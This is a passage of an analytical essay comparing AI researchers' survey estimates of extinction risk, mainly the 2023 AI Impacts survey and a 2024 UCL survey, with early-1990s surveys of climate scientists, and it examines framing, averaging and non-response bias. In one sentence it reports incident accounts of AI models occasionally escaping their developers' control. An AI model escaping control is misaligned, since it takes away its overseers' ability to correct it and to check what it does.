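# Divided AI researcher opinion on extinction risk compared with early surveys of climate scientists

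## The comparison and what is needed to judge it

Since the early 2010s, survey teams have asked artificial intelligence (AI) researchers how likely advanced AI is to lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Answers range from zero to near certainty. Climate scientists also disagreed widely about global warming when pollsters first surveyed them, around 1990, and they later came to agree on much of what had divided them.

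Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome was 5% or more, according to the team's summary, quoted by DailyAI. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10% or higher. Individual estimates vary widely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and the view of Yann LeCun, a winner of computing's Turing Award, that the probability is effectively zero.

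In October 1991 the Gallup Organization telephoned 400 American meteorologists and geophysicists and asked how likely human activity was to warm the planet by 2°C or more within 50 to 100 years. Answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione (1992) report in *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change* that 22% of the scientists gave a probability of 70% or more, 26% gave one below 30%, and 16% said they did not know.

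### Two readings of a divided field

The sceptical reading is that a real danger would have convinced the experts by now. On this view, the people who build AI systems know them best, so if most of them remain unworried after years of argument, the danger is probably small. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, came close to this position in *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI*, a June 2023 issue of his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He also passed on a remark by the language researcher Chris Manning that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community does not share the fears of a loud minority, and he praised an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen on the moral panics that greeted earlier technologies. Neither Ng nor Manning quite claimed that a real danger would have convinced the field, but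 the inference from "most researchers are unworried" to "there is little to worry about" depends on that premise.

On the early-stage reading, experts on real hazards also disagree at first, because the evidence is thin and the methods are new. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of this in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They take the split as a sign of an immature field. They concede that immaturity usually means safety, since physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. They think AI is different because companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding how they work. They also concede that disagreement among experts does not establish their own thesis. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026)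 predicts that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would yield contradictory answers and no clear majority, but that beliefs should converge as the risks become more apparent.

Climate science in 1991 fits the early-stage reading, at least in how its scientists saw the field. In the Gallup survey, 90% of respondents called the study of global climate change an "emerging science" rather than a "fairly mature" one. But a single hazard that turned out to be real shows only that experts can be divided early on about a real danger. They may be similarly divided over false alarms, and we cannot learn from the climate record how often that happens.

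### Who has drawn the climate parallel

Ng had ended his letter with a promise to talk to people who took extinction seriously. In June 2023 he spoke with one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in May and begun to speak publicly about the dangers of AI. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports that they discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus like the one climate scientists had reached on climate change. Hinton wanted a consensus because policymakers will ask researchers for technical opinions, and if those opinions diverge, others can "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". He hoped that researchers could agree on at least some of the major threats and on how urgent they are.

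Hinton and Ng did agree on a narrower question, whether chatbots understand what they are saying. Ng recalled in *AI Cancer Diagnosis Advances*, an August 2023 issue of his newsletter, that both thought language models do understand the world. They still disagreed about extinction. Later that year, VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* placed them in opposite camps, and Ng argued in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that AI was unlikely to cause human extinction and that fear of it was driving young people away from the field. Semafor reported that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

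Field, who surveyed 111 AI experts, uses the climate case to make a different point. He argues that scepticism toward climate science delayed policy and that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic in the same way, although he allows that undue alarm also does harm. He does not compare how divided the two groups of experts were, so his remark supports neither reading.

A third use of the parallel concerns institutions. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has assessed climate research since its first report in 1990. IPCC authors meet repeatedly, try to reach agreement through argument rather than voting, and use a fixed vocabulary of likelihood where they cannot agree. Bommasani found no comparable process for AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, the field's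 leading conference, start one. If he is right about the IPCC's role, time alone did not bring climate scientists to agreement, so the number of years AI researchers have had is a poor test of whether they should have agreed by now.

### Three layers of question

The climate consensus in the magazine's account of the Ng and Hinton conversation is specifically that temperatures have risen since the late 19th century, mainly because of human emissions. Hinton wanted AI researchers to agree about threats and their urgency, which is a different kind of question.

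The climate debate involves at least three questions: whether the planet is warming, whether humans are the cause, and how bad it will be. Thermometers can settle the first. The second requires attribution, which means working out how much of the observed warming comes from human activity. In 1990 the IPCC still held that the available observations did not allow scientists to attribute even a large part of the warming to the enhanced greenhouse effect. The third depends on future emissions, how ecosystems respond and what societies do, so past measurements answer it only in part. For AI, the matching questions are how capable the systems will become, how well people will be able to control them, and how bad the result will be if control fails. The match is loose, because climate scientists could test attribution against a century of records, whereas the control question concerns systems that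 nobody has built yet. There is some evidence about present systems, since Buntz (2026) notes in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that OpenAI and Anthropic have published incident reports on models that occasionally escaped their control.

An extinction question covers all three AI layers at once, which by itself tends to widen the differences between answers. Suppose one researcher gives an 80% chance that AI will far exceed human ability this century, a 50% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that the loss is permanent and severe. Multiplying these gives 20%. A colleague who says 40%, 20% and 20% gets 1.6%. Their estimates differ by a factor of two or two and a half at each step, but their final results differ by a factor of more than twelve.

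Gallup's question about 2°C of human-caused warming, by contrast, covered both cause and magnitude but not harm, so it is an imperfect comparison for the AI result. Greenpeace asked climate scientists a more comparable question in the winter of 1991–92, which was whether continued business as usual might at some point risk a runaway greenhouse effect.

### Reading the surveys

Consensus means that a large majority of relevant experts agree on a particular claim, not on a whole subject. In a 1990 survey by the newsletter *Global Environmental Change Report*, 95.8% of scientists accepted the greenhouse principle, that more heat-trapping gas would warm the climate. When asked for the probability of at least 2°C of greenhouse warming within a century, the same scientists gave answers ranging from under 10% to over 90%. AI researchers also agree on some claims and disagree on others. *The 2026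 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records points of agreement about which safety research matters. Grace and colleagues found that respondents broadly agreed that safety research deserves higher priority but differed widely on the risk of extinction.

Some of that agreement may be the "empty agreement" that Stewart and colleagues warned of, which vanishes once a question specifies the steps and their cost. Support for "more safety research" may be an example. Bommasani defines scientific consensus more strictly, as general agreement that rests on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. A formal process for reaching consensus also has risks. Oppenheimer and co-authors, among the critics cited in *Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, argued in 2007 that the IPCC's search for agreement on sea-level rise drew attention away from the full range of uncertainty.

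Spread is the distance between respondents' answers, which is distinct from how unsure each respondent is. If a hundred researchers all answer 50%, there is no spread, but each is as unsure as possible. If half answer 1% and half answer 99%, the average is still 50%, but the spread is very large and each respondent has little doubt. Many respondents to the 2023 AI survey were individually unsure. In that survey, 68% thought good outcomes from machines that surpass human workers were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Some climate scientists were unsure too. In the survey that Stewart and colleagues ran themselves, nobody's best estimate was that the planet would cool, but 28 of 100 respondents gave an uncertainty range that included cooling.

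A confidence interval measures neither of these things. It shows how precisely a sample estimates an average, and it narrows as more people answer. Grace and colleagues point out that the interval around their 2023 forecast for human-level machines was narrower because the sample was larger, not because views had converged.

The choice of average also matters. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If nine respondents answered 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 50 and 94%, the median would be 5% and the mean 20%. If the last answer were 40% instead, the mean would fall to 14% and the median would stay the same. Probabilities of extinction tend to be skewed in this way because most answers are near zero, the lowest possible answer, and a few are much higher. The median describes the middle respondent, but the mean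 is more useful to someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right and wants one pooled probability.

Neither figure shows whether opinion is split. In 1978 the US National Defense University drew on a panel of climatologists to conclude that catastrophic climatic change by 2000 was unlikely. Stewart and a co-author later objected that this conclusion came from averaging forecasts of cooling with forecasts of warming, and so did not represent a consensus.

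Results also depend on whom the surveyor asks and how. A population survey, such as Gallup's or the one by Grace and colleagues, puts short questions to many members of a profession. In an expert elicitation, an interviewer takes a small number of specialists through a structured session and records their probabilities for carefully defined quantities or events. Surveys are better at showing how opinion varies across a field, but Stewart and colleagues observed that questionnaires lead scientists to make casual judgments they would not otherwise make. Elicitation gets more thought from each person, but its results depend on who was invited.

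For AI, the choice of experts is in dispute. In the forum exchange *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus*, one commenter flatly denies that experts agree to that degree about AI as a threat to human existence. The commenter doubts that AI risk is a field of study in the way climate science is, and thinks technical researchers are perhaps the best available experts but still not good ones, because their work is to make local progress, not to forecast its global effects. Grace and colleagues similarly say that their respondents know AI research but may lack general forecasting skill.

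A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content. Grace and colleagues measured one by giving random halves of their sample different versions of a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away. The answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Because the split was random, the format probably caused the gap.

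No early climate surveys offer such a clean test, but one pair comes close. When asked whether global average temperature had risen over the previous hundred years, 81.4% of scientists said yes in the 1990 newsletter survey and 60% did in Gallup's. The newsletter survey allowed only yes or no, while 25% of Gallup's respondents chose "don't know". Without them, Gallup's figure rises to 80%, so the extra option accounts for nearly the whole difference.

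Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. A low response rate allows for this bias but does not prove it. Stewart and colleagues posted their questionnaire on a computer network for scientists and received 118 replies, then wrote to a random sample of subscribers who had not taken part. Of the 71 who gave reasons, 43 had never seen or read the questionnaire, 17 had no time, and 17 did research unrelated to climate. These reasons have little obvious connection with opinions about warming, although the 31 subscribers who ignored both messages might have had others. In the AI survey, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the sample over-represents some of those groups, but worried researchers within each group could still have been more or less likely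 to respond than unworried ones.

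## What AI researchers answer when asked about extinction

The largest body of evidence on how AI researchers judge extinction risk comes from surveys that AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ*, an October reply to critics, that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared since. The 2023 survey is therefore the latest with published results, and its answers are three years old, which is a long time in this field.

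### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues started from about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in one of six leading venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The team offered everyone $50 because in a pilot that offer had drawn substantially more replies than an unpaid invitation. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes.

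The team randomly assigned respondents different sets of questions, mainly to keep the questionnaire short. Random assignment also let them measure how the framing of a question affected the answers.

Two kinds of question mentioned extinction. In the impact question, which went to everyone, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

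Each respondent also received one of three versions of a direct question. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances". In the loss-of-control version, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

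The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares from Grace and colleagues.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact question, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Direct question, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Direct question, loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
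| Direct question, hundred-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median answer was 10% in the loss-of-control version and 5% in the general version, but the answers differed only slightly. Respondents seem to favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. The share who answered 10% or more was 47% in the general version, just short of the half needed for a median of 10%, and 51% in the loss-of-control version.

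The group that read about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 percentage points higher than the group asked about AI advances in general. This is odd because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. The standard deviations were 26 and 23 percentage points, so the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. Naming a specific mechanism apparently raised the answers.

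The impact question shows a similar inconsistency. Extremely bad outcomes include extinction and other disasters, so they ought to be at least as probable as extinction alone, unless respondents expect AI short of HLMI to do much of the damage. But their mean probability was 9%, well below the 14% to 19% from the direct questions. One possible reason is that respondents to the impact question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so a high figure for disaster left less for the others. Someone answering a direct question can write 30% without considering how likely the alternatives are. The team did not test this explanation.

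Adding the hundred-year limit, by contrast, lowered the mean as expected, by about two points. Respondents who fear a catastrophe thus seem mostly to expect it within a century.

### The spread of the answers

On the impact question, about 42% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. Another 20% said at least 5% but less than 10%, about 28% said at least 10% but less than 25%, and one in ten said 25% or more.

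Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave non-zero probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. At most 36% therefore gave extremely bad outcomes zero probability, and probably fewer did, since some of the 36% may have ruled out only extremely good ones.

The direct questions allow a rougher estimate. In the general version, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points. If the top of that range was 20%, a natural round answer, then the bottom was 1%, and no more than a quarter of respondents answered zero. In the loss-of-control version, the middle half covered 29 points, which would fit a range from 1% to 30%.

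On the impact question, at least 64% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above zero, 58% put it at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. None of these is an overwhelming majority, but those who dismiss the risk outright are also a minority.

Seniority made little difference. AI Impacts found that 56% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of the whole sample. The share was 48% among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. Researchers in industry and in universities had the same median on the direct questions, 5%. Region mattered somewhat more, with a median of 10% among those who had graduated in Asia and 5% among those who had graduated in Europe or North America.

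People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median estimate of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a subject presumably improves predictions, but people may also think about it because it already worries them. A sharper contrast in their paper is best left aside. The paper reports that 71% of those who had thought more about the subject put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. Given the sizes of the two groups, the overall figure of 38% could be right only if almost nobody in between gave such an answer.

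The direct questions also combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, and Grace concedes that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. She suspects they assigned only a small share to literal extinction, because some mentioned other kinds of disaster in their written comments. A headline reporting "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore probably overstates what the median respondent meant.

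### A survey about worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team did not ask respondents for probabilities. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online preprint repository since 2020, invited 99,516 of them at random, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their population is broader than that of AI Impacts and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

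The respondents were positive about AI overall. Some 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

The team also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers into categories, assigning up to three to each. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the team defined as fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that long-term and speculative dangers receive, and conclude that most researchers regard AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers lie in how people use it.

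The 3.4% depends on how the team defined its categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. An example they give of disempowerment, the worry that humans will eventually lose power as AI systems become more capable, is close to the outcome in the AI Impacts questions. All five categories together come to at most 12% of answers, since a single answer could fall into more than one. That is about as large as the top category, but combining the answers that mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use would produce a larger group, nearly a quarter of the total. On any reasonable count, most researchers' greatest worry is something other than losing control of AI.

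### How both results can be true

A researcher could be almost sure that deepfakes will damage elections, think there is a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction, and expect large gains in medicine and education. Her extinction estimate would match the median in the AI Impacts survey. In the UCL survey, she would name misinformation as her greatest worry and be among the 87%. These answers conflict only if a 5% chance of extinction has to be a person's main worry, and many people evidently do not think it does.

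The AI Impacts respondents gave extinction-level outcomes a median probability of 5%, but they also ranked more ordinary harms as their top concerns. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, then dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, at 73%. Misinformation and misuse are also near the top of the UCL list.

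An AI researcher can take an argument for concern about future AI seriously, consider the public discussion of it confused, and still prefer to work on something else. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 54% said the problem raised in a well-known argument for such concern, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was very important or among the most important in the field. Russell argues that a highly capable system will pursue exactly the goal people give it, even where that goal leaves out something they care about. Only 31% thought that working on this problem was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

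Another survey, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, gives some independent support. Bao and two co-authors sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public.

Someone who weighs harms by their probability would find it hard to say both that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and that there is a 5% chance of extinction, because few benefits are large enough to make up for the loss of everyone. Some respondents may think the benefits are that large. Others may have had everyday effects in mind when they compared risks with benefits, or may not have meant 5% literally. The UCL survey cannot distinguish these possibilities because it did not collect probability estimates.

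The difference between the samples and what respondents assumed may also contribute. AI Impacts told people answering the impact question to assume that HLMI would arrive. The UCL team made no such assumption and asked whether artificial general intelligence, which they left undefined, was inevitable; 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

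*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. The two questions are too different to measure a change of opinion. Support for slowing down also doesn't imply a particular probability of extinction, since fears about jobs or misuse could lead to the same answer.

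### The dispute over methods

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts approach as a whole. They complain that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the surveys. In their view, asking experts for predictions and probabilities "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" in the field and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

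This objection is only partly convincing. Answers to the probability questions varied widely, from people who ruled out disaster to people who thought it likely, and many individuals gave weight to opposite outcomes. An open question about a single worry shows the range of subjects that concern researchers, but not how sure any of them is. The objection is stronger against reports that quote only the median. It is also right about expertise because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, few answers can be close to the truth when they lie so far apart.

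Grace has two reasons for asking anyway. Commentators had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. The survey shows that this assumption is false. Governments also have to rely on some view of the future when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology. Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need closer study. The survey supports this modest claim even if every individual forecast in it is poor.

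Grace also criticises the UCL survey, whose results had appeared in an earlier form in 2025. She puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for her own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that figure counts all 7,595 questionnaires that people started. The 4,260 they analysed are about 4% of the invitations. Grace also objected that the team had dropped a fifth of the completed questionnaires and had not made clear how it chose its population. In the 2026 paper, the team describes its sampling procedure and explains that it analysed only completed questionnaires whose respondents had ticked a consent box. The team did not pay respondents, reports no comparison between them and people who did not respond, and accepts that some self-selection is likely.

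A response rate of 15% does not guarantee that respondents are representative either. If every researcher who did not take part in the AI Impacts survey would have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to about 9%. Nobody proposes a difference that extreme, but the calculation shows that any defence of the survey has to rest on why people responded.

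Grace's first defence is that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of those who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to give an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Some people will have recognised the organisers or followed the links to earlier surveys, so the invitation did not hide the subject of risk from everyone. In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, although she says this was not a careful experiment.

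Critics had also suggested that sceptics gave up when they reached the questions about extinction. Few can have done so, because 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Grace considers the worst case, in which the 5% who left were the least worried respondents and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the direct question. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers for the impact question and the 45th for the direct ones. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

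The team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. It reported that most groups responded at similar rates, but some gaps were sizeable. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Correcting for these gaps would barely change the result, because industry and university researchers had the same median and answers varied little with citations. Researchers in Asia were also somewhat under-represented. Those who had studied there gave higher probabilities, so correcting for this would probably raise the estimate.

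Grace's best evidence that worried researchers did not skew the result upward comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. If worried researchers had been more likely to respond and had raised the result, excluding everyone with a strong interest should lower it. She looked only at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the survey defined as at most a few conversations. Their median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

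This makes it very unlikely that committed activists produced the 5% median, but it does not rule out every other kind of bias. Researchers who think all talk of the distant future is a waste of time might ignore an invitation about "the future of AI progress" however dangerous they think AI is. In 2024 Grace let people who declined explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned harmful consequences they feared from this kind of research, including that long-term risks would draw attention away from systemic problems.

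The result also makes the number harder to rely on. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same median answer as everyone else, 5% may be little more than what people write when they think something is unlikely but possible.

### Percentages and odds

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks in 2022, suggests that estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. Its subjects were college graduates from the general public, not AI researchers or experienced forecasters. Some of them first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, estimates of extinction risk from AI differed between the two ways of asking by nearly six orders of magnitude, or a factor of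 hundreds of thousands. A cut by a factor of 500,000 would turn 5% into one in ten million.

The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The examples may have reminded people how small probabilities can be, and may also have suggested that the experimenters expected a tiny number. Either way, the answers changed so much with how the question was asked that they can hardly be settled beliefs.

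Grace doubts that the effect applies to her respondents. She argues that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would reach 5%. If 5% did mean something tiny, it would also be unclear what the many answers of 10% and above meant. She adds that, to her knowledge, only one study has observed the effect, and that even if others confirmed it, the lower numbers would not necessarily be better. People who have thought a lot about AI have also presumably come across other small risks, yet their estimates are slightly higher than average.

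The argument about rounding assumes that respondents already have a definite number in mind. The experiment suggests that many people don't, and that they build one from cues in the question. For them, 5% is a natural way to express "unlikely" on a scale from 0 to 100, and need not be a distortion of a smaller number. Grace's point about people who have thought more about the subject is stronger, although they may have thought more about it because they were worried. AI researchers also work with probabilities far more than most graduates do. Grace and colleagues expect this to make them less suggestible but do not claim that it makes them immune, and their own respondents gave a higher mean for loss of control than for the broader category that contains it.

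Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would be cheap and would settle much of this. Until someone does, comparisons between groups that answered the same question in the same format are more trustworthy than any single figure.

### The choice of respondents

Surveys of other groups give quite different results. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The closest comparison is the AI Impacts question about the hundred years from 2023, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The safety leaders' median is five times as high, even though their question covered a shorter period.

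Safety leaders may give higher figures because they have spent years on the arguments and the evidence and know things that most AI researchers don't. The difference may also reflect who enters the field. People rarely devote a career to a danger they consider negligible, so a sample of safety specialists will contain few sceptics even if the danger is small. A survey of current opinions can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require data on what the specialists believed before they entered the field, or on how accurate their earlier predictions were.

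The AI Impacts survey included too few specialists in existential risk to account for its result. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which Grace uses as a rough upper limit on the share who work professionally on existential risk.

Among researchers who are not safety specialists, the results still vary with the sample and the question. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 authors from two of the same conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in which the median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 216 computer science professors who answered a 2023 survey, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up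 and 17% were pessimistic.

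## What climate scientists answered between 1978 and 1992

The IPCC published its first scientific assessment, *Climate Change*, in 1990. To produce it, 170 scientists from 25 countries wrote contributions or took part in workshops, and another 200 reviewed the draft. The scientists were certain that the greenhouse effect was real and that emissions were strengthening it. They predicted that without limits on emissions the planet would warm by about 0.3°C per decade during the next century, with an uncertainty range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. They were less sure whether emissions had already warmed it. Temperatures had risen by 0.3°C to 0.6°C over the previous hundred years, but natural variability could produce a change of that size, and they thought it unlikely that anyone would detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more.

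John Houghton, who chaired the working group, wrote in the foreword of a "high degree of consensus" among authors and reviewers, but acknowledged a minority whose opinions they could not accommodate. In a column that year, the environmental writer Donella Meadows quoted a stronger claim from *Science* magazine, that there was "virtual unanimity among greenhouse experts" that warming was coming and would have serious consequences. Researchers who surveyed individual scientists found much less agreement than that, except on the basics.

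### A panel split between cooling and warming

In the mid-1970s, climate scientists argued in public over whether the planet was warming or heading for an ice age. Droughts had cut harvests in several parts of the world, and American officials wanted to know what climate to plan for. The National Defense University (NDU) mailed a questionnaire to 28 experts, chosen partly for the diversity of their views. Nineteen answered its question about temperature. Each took a graph of past temperatures across most of the northern hemisphere and drew three lines extending it to the year 2000. The experts judged that the actual temperature was equally likely to end up above or below their middle line, with a 1-in-10 chance of falling below their lowest line and a 1-in-10 chance of rising above their highest.

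The NDU published its conclusions in 1978 but left out the individual answers. In their 1985 critique, *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting*, Stewart and Glantz used the grouped figures to show how far apart the panel had been. One member expected large cooling, three moderate cooling, ten little change, four moderate warming and one large warming. The ranges given by the two members at the extremes did not overlap.

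The NDU team averaged the 19 sets of probabilities and reported that the climate in 2000 would most likely resemble that of the previous thirty years. The average gave this outcome, "little change", a probability of only 30%, with 35% for a colder climate and 35% for a warmer one. It ranked above "moderate cooling" only because the team had given it a wider band, 0.3°C compared with 0.25°C. The average probability for each tenth of a degree was the same in both.

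Ten of the 19 panel members did hold the middle view, so it was not just a product of averaging. But the NDU had not picked a representative panel, so that number may reflect who was invited more than what the field believed. The team also gave the members it rated as more expert up to four times as much weight as others, which made little difference. Stewart and Glantz calculated that giving quadruple weight to everyone who expected warming would have raised the average forecast only from 0.11°C to 0.29°C. One of the organisers told them that the raw data no longer existed, so nobody can rerun the analysis with the original answers.

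Scholars disagree about how many scientists outside the panel expected cooling. Stewart and Glantz thought one could argue that cooling was the prevailing view in the early 1970s, whereas Peterson (2008) calls the consensus on cooling a myth. Four of the panel's 19 members expected cooling, which doesn't support the idea of a consensus, but a group chosen for its diversity can't settle the matter. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), part of an online history from the American Institute of Physics, reports that scientists had come to regard warming as the most likely outcome by the end of the 1970s. In a March 1990 survey of researchers by the newsletter *Global Environmental Change Report*, only 1.9% predicted cooling over the next hundred years.

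Agreement on the amount and cause of warming came more slowly. In the early 1980s most climate scientists still saw themselves as "groping about in a fog", in the words of the AIP history. In June 1988 the NASA climate modeller James Hansen told a Congressional hearing that he was 99% confident a long-term warming trend was under way and strongly suspected the greenhouse effect was the cause. Many climate experts thought he had gone beyond the evidence, and some respected scientists rebuked him in public.

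### How fast the planet would warm

The most detailed evidence of opinion at the end of this period comes from the survey that Stewart and colleagues began in November 1991. They posted it on SCIENCEnet, a network that had more than 4,000 subscribers, most of them ocean or atmospheric scientists. Of the 118 people who replied by the end of January, 107 were in the United States or Canada and 104 had doctorates. Eighty-one said much of their research dealt directly with global climate change.

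The team quoted the IPCC's prediction of 0.2°C to 0.5°C per decade and asked for the probability that the rate of warming during the next century would fall within that range. Answers ran from 0 to 100%, with a mean of 59%. The most common answer was 50%, with a second peak at 90%. Anyone who answered less than 90% had to give their own estimate in the next question, and the team suspected this cut-off had produced the second peak.

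The respondents' best estimates of the rate of warming ran from zero to 0.8°C per decade. Of the 97 usable estimates, 50 were below the IPCC's figure of 0.3°C, including ten of zero, and eight were above it. The other 39 matched the IPCC's figure, but fewer than 39 scientists had arrived at it independently, because the team entered the IPCC's figures for everyone who had given its range a probability of 90% or more.

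The scientists also gave a range that they thought had a 90% chance of being right. Sixty-five out of 100 set their lower limit below the IPCC's 0.2°C, and only five set it higher. Their upper limits were more evenly split, with 31 above the IPCC's 0.5°C and 27 below it. Those who doubted the IPCC's range therefore mostly thought that warming could be slower than its lower limit.

It is hard to tell how much of this was disagreement about the climate. The IPCC's prediction assumed that emissions would continue unrestricted, but Stewart and colleagues asked what would actually happen. A scientist who fully trusted the IPCC but expected governments to impose strict controls could have answered 0.1°C per decade, the IPCC's own prediction for that case. Twenty-seven of the 97 best estimates were 0.1°C or lower. Some of those respondents may have been optimistic about policy rather than sceptical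 about warming, but they had no way to show this on the questionnaire. The AI surveys have a similar problem, because a researcher's estimate of extinction risk depends partly on the precautions she expects people to take.

### Three points of view

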